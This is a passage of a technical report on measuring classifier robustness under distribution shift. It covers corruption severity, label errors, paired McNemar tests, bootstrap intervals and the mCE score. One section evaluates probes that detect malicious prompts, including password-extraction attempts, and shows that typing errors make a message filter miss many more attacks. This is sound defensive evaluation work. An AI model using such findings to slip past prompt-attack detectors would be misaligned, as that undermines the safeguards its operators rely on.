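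### How severe the change should be

Severity levels are not comparable across corruptions. Level 3 fog may hide an object that stays visible under level 3 brightness. Average accuracy over the levels also depends on how often each level occurs. Suppose a classifier's accuracy at levels 1 to 5 is 90%, 85%, 75%, 60% and 40%. The plain average is 70%. At a site where 60% of images are at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 10% at level 3, accuracy would be 87%. A tester who wants to predict accuracy at a particular site should measure how severe the corruption is there and weight the levels to match.

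To compare different corruptions with one another, the tester needs a common scale, and human accuracy can provide one. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, built such a scale from an existing record of people sorting distorted images into 16 classes. For each distortion at each strength, they:

1. converted each person's accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), on which a fall from 99% to 98% counts for much more than one from 60% to 59%;
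2. subtracted the average log-odds on undistorted images from the average on distorted ones;
3. divided the difference by the standard deviation of the log-odds on undistorted images.

The result is an effect size called Glass's Δ. Suppose the average log-odds correspond to 95% accuracy on undistorted images and 80% on distorted ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then Δ = (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5 = −3.1. Another distortion with the same Δ is equally hard for people, even if it looks very different.

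Xu and colleagues scored 65 conditions this way and used statistical clustering to sort the scores into four groups called reference, near, far and extreme. They left the extreme group out when comparing models with people, because people did no better than chance on it. The scale is still rough, since only four people saw each condition and the far group contains too few conditions to be well defined.

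People and classifiers can also find different images difficult. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people and 58 vision models on six new distortions. When stickers or geometric shapes covered parts of the image, the best model was far more accurate than the best person. Dropping every condition in which people fail would therefore remove some images that a classifier can handle. That is reasonable in a study of whether models fail as people do, but not in a test of a classifier that will have to process those images anyway.

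Whatever the scale, it helps to test at several strengths. Dünkel and colleagues found that the ranking of more than 40 classifiers could change with the strength of the effect, so a test at one strength may favour the wrong model. They also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets it wrong. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, varied 14 corruptions continuously, from the original image to the loss of all visible information, and found weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed.

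### Whether the labels still hold

Perturbing an input can accidentally change its correct label. A typing error that turns "I can not recommend it" into "I can now recommend it" reverses the meaning of a review, and turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. If the test set keeps the original label, a classifier that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 4% of the perturbed inputs have wrong labels and accuracy drops by 6 percentage points, up to 4 of those points may be due to the labels.

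*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a vision model's internal representations, leaves out the highest severity level of ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test, because the corruption often hides the object.

The simplest way to check that perturbed inputs still match their original labels is to show a random sample to people who don't know those labels and ask them to label it. It helps to mix in some clean inputs, since people make mistakes on those too. If none of 300 perturbed inputs has lost its label, the tester can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all the perturbed inputs have.

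Generated images may include too many failures to remove by hand. Dünkel and colleagues compared automatic filters on images that people had checked. A filter based on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, removed 90% of the images that no longer showed their class, but it also removed 36% of the good ones. The good images it removed tended to be hard to classify, so accuracy on the remaining images fell less than it should have. Their own filter, which combined CLIP with a second model, removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good ones. They kept models trained on ImageNet out of the filter because the classifiers under test had learned from the same data. In the extreme case, a tester who filters with the classifier under test removes its errors and finds no drop in accuracy.

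When people can't classify the perturbed inputs, the tester can train a classifier on similar ones to see whether any usable information is left. Li and colleagues did this with more than 336,000 distorted images from ImageNet's training set. One large model's average accuracy across the six distortions rose from 57.2% to 87.7%. Most of the images therefore still held enough information to be classified, although the trained model may have relied on traces that no person would use.

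### Label errors in the clean data

Corrupted copies inherit any wrong labels in the clean set, and wrong labels are common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that contradicted a model's predictions, and five workers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten datasets, and was 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.8% for ImageNet.

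These are lower limits because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm hadn't flagged. Volkov and colleagues, who checked every ImageNet validation image, judged about 12% of the labels wrong. Another 2026 analysis of the same annotations gives 11.1%, and an older relabelling by other people gives 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on only 86% of the images about whether the original label is right, so some of these "errors" are matters of judgement.

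The effect of wrong labels on accuracy drift depends on how the tester built the shifted set. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong and, for simplicity, that the classifier never reproduces a wrong label. Its measured accuracy is then (1 − e) times its accuracy on correctly labelled inputs. If clean and corrupted images share the same labels and e = 12%, a true drop of 10 points is measured as 8.8 points, which is a fairly small distortion.

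Label errors can distort the comparison more when the shifted data are newly collected. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on correctly labelled inputs in both sets, but 2% of the clean labels and 8% of the new ones are wrong. The measured accuracies are 93.1% and 87.4%, so the tester reports a drop of 5.7 points that comes entirely from label errors. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 4.4% of labels are wrong in the new ImageNet test set by Recht and colleagues, and at least 5.6% in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. They measure how much more often two strong models give the same answer and contradict the label on these sets than on ImageNet. But the two models may well share more mistakes on drawings than on photographs, so the true rates of label error could be lower than these figures.

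The risk of wrong labels is greatest when a benchmark's builders keep only the inputs that existing models get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and found 1,892 that all of them missed. Of those for which the relabelling gave a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. This selection kept about 21% of all the mislabelled images in the validation set, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the images it kept were the kind it is meant to find, namely correctly labelled images of a single object where no model named anything that was there.

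Careful curation can prevent this. To build ImageNet-A, people picked clear images of single objects from photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Guo found that about 10% of the labels in a sample of it were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. The paper recommends that benchmark builders first try their selection rule on a relabelled dataset and report how many of the selected images have wrong labels.

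Correcting the labels may not change which model looks best. In tests by Northcutt and colleagues, the ranking of models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 stayed the same. Volkov and colleagues found a larger effect when they compared different types of model. Their new labels allow several correct answers per image. With these labels, the accuracy of the language model GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet labels, stayed at about 91%, so the old labels had exaggerated the gap between them.

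### Changes the model has already seen

When ImageNet-C was built, it was reasonable to assume that a model trained on ImageNet had seen few blurred or noisy pictures. Many newer models are trained on billions of lightly filtered web images, including many bad photographs. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a public collection of this kind, and easily found pictures with corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. A newer model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it was trained on similar images.

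In one experiment, training on the test's own distortions raised average accuracy on distorted images by about 30 points, while accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. You could not tell from the clean score that the model had trained on the distortions.

LAION-C uses six deliberately strange distortions, including mosaics made of other pictures, bent vertical strips and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each has five levels of intensity, and the team set the highest so that either people or a standard network would do no better than guessing. As evidence that these distortions are less familiar than the old corruptions, Li and colleagues cite models' lower accuracy on them and their greater distance from typical LAION images in CLIP's representation (about 70, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C). The lower accuracy is weak evidence, because a familiar distortion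 can also be hard if it is strong enough. The distance is better evidence, but it depends on which model computes it.

ImageNet-C is still a fair test of how well a classifier copes with blur, even if the classifier has seen blur in training. But it's no longer a good guide to how a web-trained model will cope with a change that nobody foresaw. LAION-C is better for that purpose, though only until its distortions enter the training data. LAION-C's images are also unlike anything a camera produces, so its scores don't predict accuracy in fog or rain.

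A tester can check for overlap by searching the training data, if they are public, or by asking the developer. For many commercial models neither works, and the tester has to report the overlap as unknown.

### Holding out a whole source

A developer with labelled data from several sources can make a shifted test set without collecting anything. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled data at random into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Every source then appears in both training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing splits the data by source instead:

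1. Search for duplicates across datasets, and merge datasets that share a template.
2. Set one dataset aside completely.
3. Train on all the others, without using the missing dataset to choose settings or thresholds.
4. Test on the missing dataset and save the prediction for each input.
5. Repeat until every dataset has been the missing one.
6. Report the result for each dataset and for all of them together, next to the cross-validation result.

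In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin applied this to detectors of malicious prompts, using the same kind of probe that Wang and colleagues tested. Fomin used 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two datasets used the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 to hold out one at a time.

The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

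| Language model under the probe | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, source held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the probe misordered 0.4% of malicious–harmless pairs in cross-validation and 8.8% when the source was held out. Cross-validation would also have hidden the differences between the four language models, since all had a cross-validated AUC above 0.99. Pooling scores from different probes may explain part of the drop in AUC on held-out sources. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so the pooled AUC often compares a malicious prompt scored by one probe with a harmless prompt scored by another, and separately trained probes may not use the same scale.

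Accuracy also fell on single datasets, which pooling can't explain. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, the probe classified 99.5% of new prompts correctly when it had trained on other Mosscap prompts, and 79.4% when it hadn't. For the six datasets with an official test set, the difference ranged from 1 to 25 points, although the two accuracies for each dataset were measured on different samples of prompts.

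Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always naming the largest dataset. So a probe could easily have used the source as a shortcut, but this doesn't prove that it did. Removing the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features caused the gap.

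The result also depends on what counts as a source. About a tenth of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. When one copy is held out, the other stays in the training data, so the held-out results are probably slightly too good. Similar datasets cause the same problem on a larger scale. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests, and when Fomin held out both together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. A developer who expects new kinds of attack should hold out whole categories.

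The sample size for a claim about new sources is the number of sources. Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the held-out AUC on Llama, which is narrow because there are many prompts. But accuracy on the 17 held-out datasets averaged 80.6% and ranged from 43% to 100%. If we treat these datasets as a random sample of possible sources, that average is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and adding more prompts from the same 17 sources would barely reduce this uncertainty.

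## Counting true and false predictions before and after a perturbation

A tester who has labelled inputs and a perturbed copy of each can count exactly which predictions changed. Suppose she tests a filter for malicious messages on 1,000 messages, of which 100 are malicious. She then adds typing errors to every message, checks that people would still give each one the same label, and runs the filter again. These invented counts are the result:

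| | Clean | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (attacks caught) | 90 | 60 |
| False negatives (attacks missed) | 10 | 40 |
| True negatives | 882 | 891 |
| False positives (false alarms) | 18 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Precision | 83.3% | 87.0% |

Accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, but the filter missed four times as many attacks. The drop is small because only a tenth of the messages are attacks, and because nine fewer false alarms offset part of the 30 extra misses. With typing errors, the filter labeled 69 messages "malicious" instead of 108, which reduced both false alarms and detections. Precision rose, so someone who saw only accuracy and precision would probably conclude, wrongly, that the filter copes well with typing errors.

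### How class frequency changes precision

If π is the share of messages that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

A confusion table with a fixed total has only three degrees of freedom, as Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never Mind the Metrics*, point out, so these three rates determine all the others. The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

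precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × r / f.

The ratio r/f is 90/2 = 45 on the clean messages and 60/1 = 60 on the perturbed ones. Precision is therefore higher on the messages with typing errors, whatever share of messages are attacks, even though the filter now misses 40% of the attacks.

Test sets often contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does. The next table keeps recall and the false-positive rate fixed and changes only that share.

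| Share of malicious messages | Precision, clean | Precision, typing errors | Accuracy drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 14.5 points |
| 10% | 83.3% | 87.0% | 2.1 points |
| 1% | 31.3% | 37.7% | −0.7 points |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 5.7% | −1.0 points |

When 1% of messages are malicious, more than two-thirds of the filter's alarms are false even without typing errors, although the same filter had 83% precision in the test. When less than about 3.2% of messages are malicious, typing errors raise accuracy instead of lowering it, even though they make the filter miss four times as many attacks.

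Precision figures from two test sets are therefore comparable only if the sets have the same share of positives. Perturbed copies keep that share, but newly collected data usually don't. The tester can instead compare recall and false-positive rates, or recalculate both precisions for the share of positives she expects in use. The recalculated figure may be very uncertain. The false-positive rate of 1.0% is based on nine false alarms, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.5% to 1.9%. If 1% of inputs are attacks, that uncertainty alone means precision could be anywhere from 24% to 53%.

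### Pairing each message with its copy

The two columns of counts don't show which messages changed. For that, the tester has to match each message with its perturbed copy:

| | Right with typing errors | Wrong with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the clean message** | 937 | 35 |
| **Wrong on the clean message** | 14 | 14 |

Messages that the filter got right both times, or wrong both times, add nothing to the difference between the two accuracies. The drift is therefore

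(35 − 14) / 1,000 = 2.1 points,

but 35 + 14 = 49 messages moved between right and wrong, or 4.9%. It helps to split these by class as well:

| | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious (100) | 58 | 32 | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless (900) | 879 | 3 | 12 | 6 |

After the change, the filter missed 32 of the 90 attacks it used to catch, or 36%, and blocked only 3 of the 882 harmless messages it used to let through. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of language models that write checks for circuit designs, recommends reporting the share of formerly correct answers that a change breaks separately from the drift. Here that share is 35 of 972, or 3.6%. A change that repairs more answers than it breaks raises accuracy, but it may still break many answers that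 users relied on. The attack success rate, which researchers use for worst-case perturbations, is a similar share.

The tester needs to save the prediction for every input, because nobody can reconstruct the paired table from the two confusion tables. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, give the limits. In a class of n inputs, if the classifier gets a of them right before the change and b after it, the number it gets right both times lies between max(0, a + b − n) and min(a, b). For the malicious messages this is between 50 and 60, and for the harmless ones between 873 and 882. The two confusion tables therefore show only that between 39 and 77 messages changed between right and wrong, when the actual number was 49.

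### McNemar's test

Could a split of 35 to 14 be luck? If typing errors were just as likely to repair a prediction as to break one, the 49 changes would divide like 49 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far the split is from even. With b for the number that went from right to wrong and c for the reverse, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 21² / 49 = 441 / 49 = 9.0.

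If typing errors had no overall effect on accuracy, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 9.0 about 0.3% of the time. This is good evidence that typing errors lower the filter's accuracy on messages of this kind, at least with the same share of attacks. The test doesn't indicate how large the drop is, so the tester should also give a confidence interval:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √((b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³),

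which comes to 2.1 ± 1.4 points, or 0.7 to 3.5. Treating the clean and perturbed messages as two unrelated samples would give ± 1.7. The advantage of pairing can be much greater. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, consider a language model before and after compression, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. With accuracy around 50% and a tenth of the answers changing between right and wrong, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is.

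The 0.3% comes from an approximation that is less reliable when few inputs change. The exact version of the test adds up coin-toss probabilities:

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) × (1/2)^(b + c), for i from 0 to the smaller of b and c.

For 35 and 14, the exact test gives p = 0.0038 and the approximation gives 0.0027, so the choice of test hardly matters. It matters more in a worked example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), where a new method fixes eight of 20 items and breaks one. There the exact test gives p = 0.039 and the approximation gives 0.020.

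Statisticians disagree about which version to use. *Lost in the Request* (2026), which tests email assistants on reworded requests, uses the exact test because half of its comparisons had 18 or fewer changed items. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too cautious. They favour the approximation or a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For the filter, the mid-p value is 0.0026. The tester should choose a version before seeing the result.

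A test on all messages can also hide opposite changes in the two classes. The statistic is (32 − 2)²/34 = 26.5 for the malicious messages and (3 − 12)²/15 = 5.4 for the harmless ones. Both exceed 3.84, so the filter got worse on attacks and better on harmless messages. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* reports McNemar's test on all images and a separate test of recall for each disease, and explains that the two may disagree because they measure different things. For a filter meant to catch attacks, the test on malicious messages matters more.

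### When accuracy stays the same

A large p-value doesn't show that either the predictions or the accuracy stayed the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports an extreme case in which compressing a language model made 34 of its right answers wrong and 34 of its wrong answers right, on a set of 198 questions. Accuracy was identical and McNemar's test gave p = 1.0, although about a third of the answers had changed between right and wrong. Singh collected 1,707 such comparisons. Accuracy was exactly the same before and after compression in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145, some answers had changed between right and wrong.

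Perturbed inputs can produce the same pattern. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) replaced medical terms in questions about mammograms with plainer words. The model InternVL3-8B changed 38% of its answers about breast density. It went from right to wrong on 675 images and from wrong to right on 731, so accuracy rose by an insignificant 1.3 points. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would not learn that many individual answers depend on the wording of the question.

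To support a claim that accuracy has not changed, a tester needs to declare in advance how large a difference she would ignore. She can then check whether a 90% confidence interval for the drift lies entirely within that margin. If the true drift is zero and a share d of the inputs changes between right and wrong, the number of inputs needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

(2.93 / margin)² × d.

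With d = 4.9% and a margin of one point, this is about 4,200 messages, more than four times as many as in the example. Halving the margin would quadruple the number.

Some of a language model's answers change even when the input doesn't. Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice on Llama-3.1 8B with random sampling turned off, and 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Rounding error caused these changes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that, for most of the closed models it tested, reordering multiple-choice options changed answers about as often as repeating the identical question. Anyone testing a language model should therefore run the clean inputs at least twice and compare the number of changes between those runs with the number after the perturbation.

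### More than two classes

A two-class filter that changes a wrong prediction always lands on the right one. With three or more classes it may also move from one wrong label to another. Wei and colleagues therefore sort the pairs into five outcomes. Suppose a different filter labels messages as harmless, spam or phishing, and a test on 1,000 messages gives these counts:

| Clean message, then perturbed copy | Messages |
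|---|---|
| Right both times | 850 |
| Right, then wrong | 50 |
| Wrong, then right | 20 |
| The same wrong label both times | 30 |
| One wrong label, then a different wrong label | 50 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, so the drift is 3 points. The filter switches between right and wrong on 70 messages, but its predicted label changes on 120. The other 50 go from one wrong label to another, which affects neither accuracy nor McNemar's test but may matter to users. For example, a phishing message mislabeled as spam stays out of the inbox, but it gets through if a typing error changes the label to "harmless". A table of old labels against new ones, made separately for each correct class, would show these changes.

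Papers differ on whether a change from one wrong answer to another counts as a flip. This report counts it, as ImageNet-P does, but *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counts only changes between right and wrong. Including wrong-to-wrong changes would have raised its figures for multiple-choice tests by 20% to 40% in most cases.

In some tests, nearly all the changes are from one wrong answer to another. Nam and colleagues also shuffled the answer options and added a few fillers such as "Not Applicable". When asked to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 99% of its answers, but only 171 of several thousand went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy fell only from 2.4% to 1.6% because the model was almost always wrong to begin with. In more than half of all cases, it switched to "None of the above" or one of the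 fillers.

Dutta and colleagues found that compression broke about as many correct answers as it repaired wrong ones, even though, with four options, a wrong answer that changes has only about a one in three chance of becoming correct. Confidence was lower on wrong answers, so a small disturbance changed those more often. In one compressed version of Llama-2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Gains and losses may well balance in the same way under slight perturbations of the input, but this isn't guaranteed. Shuffling the options made MedGemma-4B lose 1,685 correct answers on the suspicion scale and gain only 431.

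### Three definitions of an error

All these counts compare the prediction for a perturbed copy with the original message's label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, show that researchers have used three different standards for deciding whether the new prediction is an error:

- **Prediction change.** The prediction for the copy differs from the prediction for the original.
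- **Corrupted instance.** The prediction for the copy differs from the correct label of the original.
- **Error region.** The prediction for the copy differs from the correct label of the copy itself.

The message "Do not send us your password" is harmless, but if a typing error removes "not", it becomes an attack. The table applies each definition to this message and one other.

| Message | Correct label, original → copy | Prediction, original → copy | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
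|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" disappears and the filter notices | harmless → malicious | harmless → malicious | Error | Error | Correct |
| "Not" disappears and the filter misses it | harmless → malicious | harmless → harmless | Correct | Correct | Error |
| The filter catches an attack only after a typing error | malicious → malicious | harmless → malicious | Error | Correct | Correct |

In the top row the filter is right both times, but two of the definitions count an error. A perfect classifier can therefore do badly under either of them, as Diochnos and colleagues point out, but it never makes an error under the error-region definition. The middle row is more dangerous, because the same two definitions count no error when the filter lets an attack through.

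If the perturbation doesn't change the correct label, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. If the classifier was also right about every original, the prediction-change definition agrees with them. In the 1,000-message case, the perturbation changes no correct labels, so the first two definitions both give 49 errors. Prediction change also gives 49, but only by coincidence. Only 35 messages are errors under all three definitions. The other 14 prediction changes are messages that the filter got wrong before the perturbation and right after it, and the other 14 errors under the first two definitions are messages that it got wrong both times.

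Diochnos and colleagues show how far the definitions can diverge, using rules that label a string of 0s and 1s "positive" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the correct rule requires two particular bits to be 1, while the learned rule requires those two and 18 others. In a random string, about ten of those 20 bits are 0, so it usually takes about ten bit changes to change the learned rule's prediction, and the rule looks very robust by the prediction-change definition. But it takes only one change on average to set the correct rule's two bits to 1, which makes the correct label positive while the learned rule almost always still outputs "negative". Standard learning algorithms can produce such overlong rules.

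The error-region definition is the best in principle, because users want the right answer for the input they have. However, it requires a correct label for every perturbed copy, which is expensive. Most tests therefore use the corrupted-instance definition, which reuses the original labels. This works well as long as someone has checked on a sample of the copies that those labels still apply. Prediction change can be counted on any amount of unlabelled data, but a filter that labels everything harmless would get a perfect score because its prediction never changes.

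Comparing the predictions made after a perturbation with both the labels and the earlier predictions can help explain a poor result. Ding, Lui and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. When images had extremely saturated colours, attacks rarely changed the classifiers' predictions, but many of those predictions were already wrong. The remedy in that case would be to improve clean accuracy rather than protection against perturbations.

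Some tests deliberately change the correct label, so a model that keeps the same prediction makes a mistake. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) pairs each harmful example with a harmless version that differs as little as possible. It reports how often a model gives the two versions different labels, and how often it gets both right. If a model gives different labels on 80% of the pairs and gets both right on 60%, it reversed the labels on the other 20%. *VisualFLIP* (2026) edits images so that the answer to a question changes. It counts how often a model gives the same answer to both images, among the pairs where it gets at least one right. Adding such pairs to a test of typing errors would expose the filter that labels everything harmless.

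### Several perturbed copies of one input

Testers often make several copies of each message, for example with different random typing errors. This gives a better idea of how such changes affect the filter's prediction for that message, but the copies are not independent. They share the same wording and difficulty, so if the filter misclassifies one copy, it will probably misclassify the others too.

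Suppose the tester makes ten copies of each of the 1,000 messages, and all ten copies of a message get the same prediction. She learns nothing from the extra nine. But if she counts each copy separately, 350 pairs go from right to wrong and 140 from wrong to right, and McNemar's statistic becomes 210²/490 = 90 instead of 9. The confidence interval for the drift shrinks from ± 1.4 points to ± 0.4. Predictions on real copies differ somewhat, so the correct statistic and interval lie between these extremes.

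Ignoring groups of related questions can make the standard error much too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors calculated with and without accounting for these groups. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times as large as the one that ignored the groups. It was three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.1 times as large on another reading test.

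A simple remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples by original input. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes the procedure for repeated medical tests on the same animal. For the messages, it works like this:

1. Put each original message in a group with all its copies and their predictions.
2. Draw 1,000 groups at random with replacement, so that some come up several times and others not at all.
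3. Keep every copy in the chosen groups, and compute the drift, the recall or whatever else is of interest.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% confidence interval.

A bootstrap should not draw individual copies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a bootstrap over correlated rows understates the uncertainty just as an ordinary test on those rows does. When only an overall rate survives, the paper falls back on a Wilson interval that uses the number of prompts, 52, as the sample size instead of the 670 answers to them. This is cautious because it assumes that repeated answers to a prompt add no information.

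McNemar's test needs a correction too. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses a version by Durkalski and colleagues. For each original k with n_k copies, let b_k be the number of copies that went from right to wrong and c_k the number that went from wrong to right. The statistic is

(Σ (b_k − c_k)/n_k)² / Σ ((b_k − c_k)/n_k)².

With ten identical copies per message, each changed message contributes +1 or −1, and the result is 21²/49 = 9.0, the same as with a single copy. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, repeats every scene three times. These repeats may make the uncorrected test's p-values too small, so the study relies on intervals from resampling whole scenes.

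Correcting for groups doesn't always change the conclusion. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested a method that improved 86 answers about molecular formulas and harmed 6, a net gain of 80. The 444 pairs of answers came from only 141 prompts, but resampling whole prompts still gave an interval of 62 to 99 for the net gain, well above zero.

The group to resample may be larger than one input and its copies. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, a study of eye disease, resampled 874 patients instead of their 1,744 images, because most patients had contributed a photograph of each eye. If one author wrote many of the messages, the tester should resample authors. Resampling authors can leave few groups, however many copies of each message there are, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that standard errors corrected for groups can be unreliable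 when data are scarce.

Resampling messages also accounts only for variation from the choice of messages. If one program produced all the typing errors, the interval shows how the drift might vary with other messages and the same program. To find out whether people's typing errors would cause similar drift, the tester needs some messages typed by people.

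## Scores for robustness to common perturbations

The paired counts for the message filter describe one perturbation at one strength. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, so each model gets 75 accuracies. Researchers use several scores to summarize results like these, and two scores with the same name may differ in their baseline or formula.

### Accuracy by type and severity

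The full table of accuracies is the most informative result. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested a cascade, in which a small network answers when it is confident and passes other images to a larger one. They used small images with the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C:

| Test images | Clean accuracy | Noise, mildest to harshest | Weather effects, mildest to harshest |
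|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 92% | about 58% to 38% | about 90% to 75% |
| 100 classes | 74% | about 46% to 10% | about 68% to 42% |

On the ten-class images, the mildest noise lowered accuracy by about 34 points, twice as much as the harshest weather effects, a difference that a single average would not show.

The simplest summary is that average. If E_s,c is the share of images a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, then

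average corruption error = (1/15) × Σ_c (1/5) × Σ_s E_s,c.

*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the share of all corrupted images that a model misclassifies, alongside a standardised figure. The share is easy to interpret, but it gives every type and level of corruption the same weight, however rare.

### Corruption error and mCE

Some corruptions are harder than others. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, adjusts for this by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

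CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet).

This is the corruption error. Here is an invented case for one type of corruption:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 250 |
| Baseline's error | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 395 |

The corruption error is 250/395 = 63%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, and lower is better.

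Although people write mCE with a percent sign, it isn't the percentage of images a model misclassifies. The model in the table has an mCE of 63% but gets half of the images wrong. AlexNet has an mCE of 100% by definition, but its published error rates average 79%. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and misclassifies about 61% of the corrupted images. The score can also exceed 100%, as it does for the small network SqueezeNet (104.4%).

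Dividing by the baseline also makes mistakes on easier corruptions count more. AlexNet gets 56.5% of brightened images wrong and 92.3% of images with impulse noise, which looks like scattered specks. One more percentage point of error therefore adds 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness, but only 1.1 points for impulse noise. A model can improve its mCE by doing slightly better on the easy corruptions and slightly worse on the hard ones, even if its total number of mistakes stays the same.

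Any baseline can be used, according to the original paper, but scores with different baselines aren't comparable. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test of models that read handwritten Tamil characters, uses the network VGG16-BN as its baseline. ConvNeXt scored 0.75 and MnasNet 1.85, although MnasNet's clean accuracy was above 97%. These scores show how the two models compare with each other, but not how many characters either misread, and they shouldn't be compared with an mCE from ImageNet-C.

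Even two ImageNet-C scores may not be exactly comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* warns that papers have prepared the images in slightly different ways, and it takes its AlexNet error rates from a later paper rather than the original. A difference of a point or two between scores from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

### Relative mCE

A model that makes few mistakes on clean images has a head start on corrupted ones. To measure only the decline, the relative corruption error subtracts the clean error at every level:

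relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_s,c − E_clean) / Σ_s (E_s,c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)).

Suppose the clean errors in the invented case are 24% for the model and 43.5% for the baseline. The result is

(250 − 5 × 24) / (395 − 5 × 43.5) = 130/177.5 = 73%.

The formula in the original paper has no brackets around the subtraction, so a reader might subtract the clean error only once, which would give 64%. The paper's results match the version with brackets. The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 types.

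The two scores can rank models differently. Call the model above A, and compare it with a model B that is less accurate on clean images:

| | Clean error | Errors at levels 1 to 5 | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
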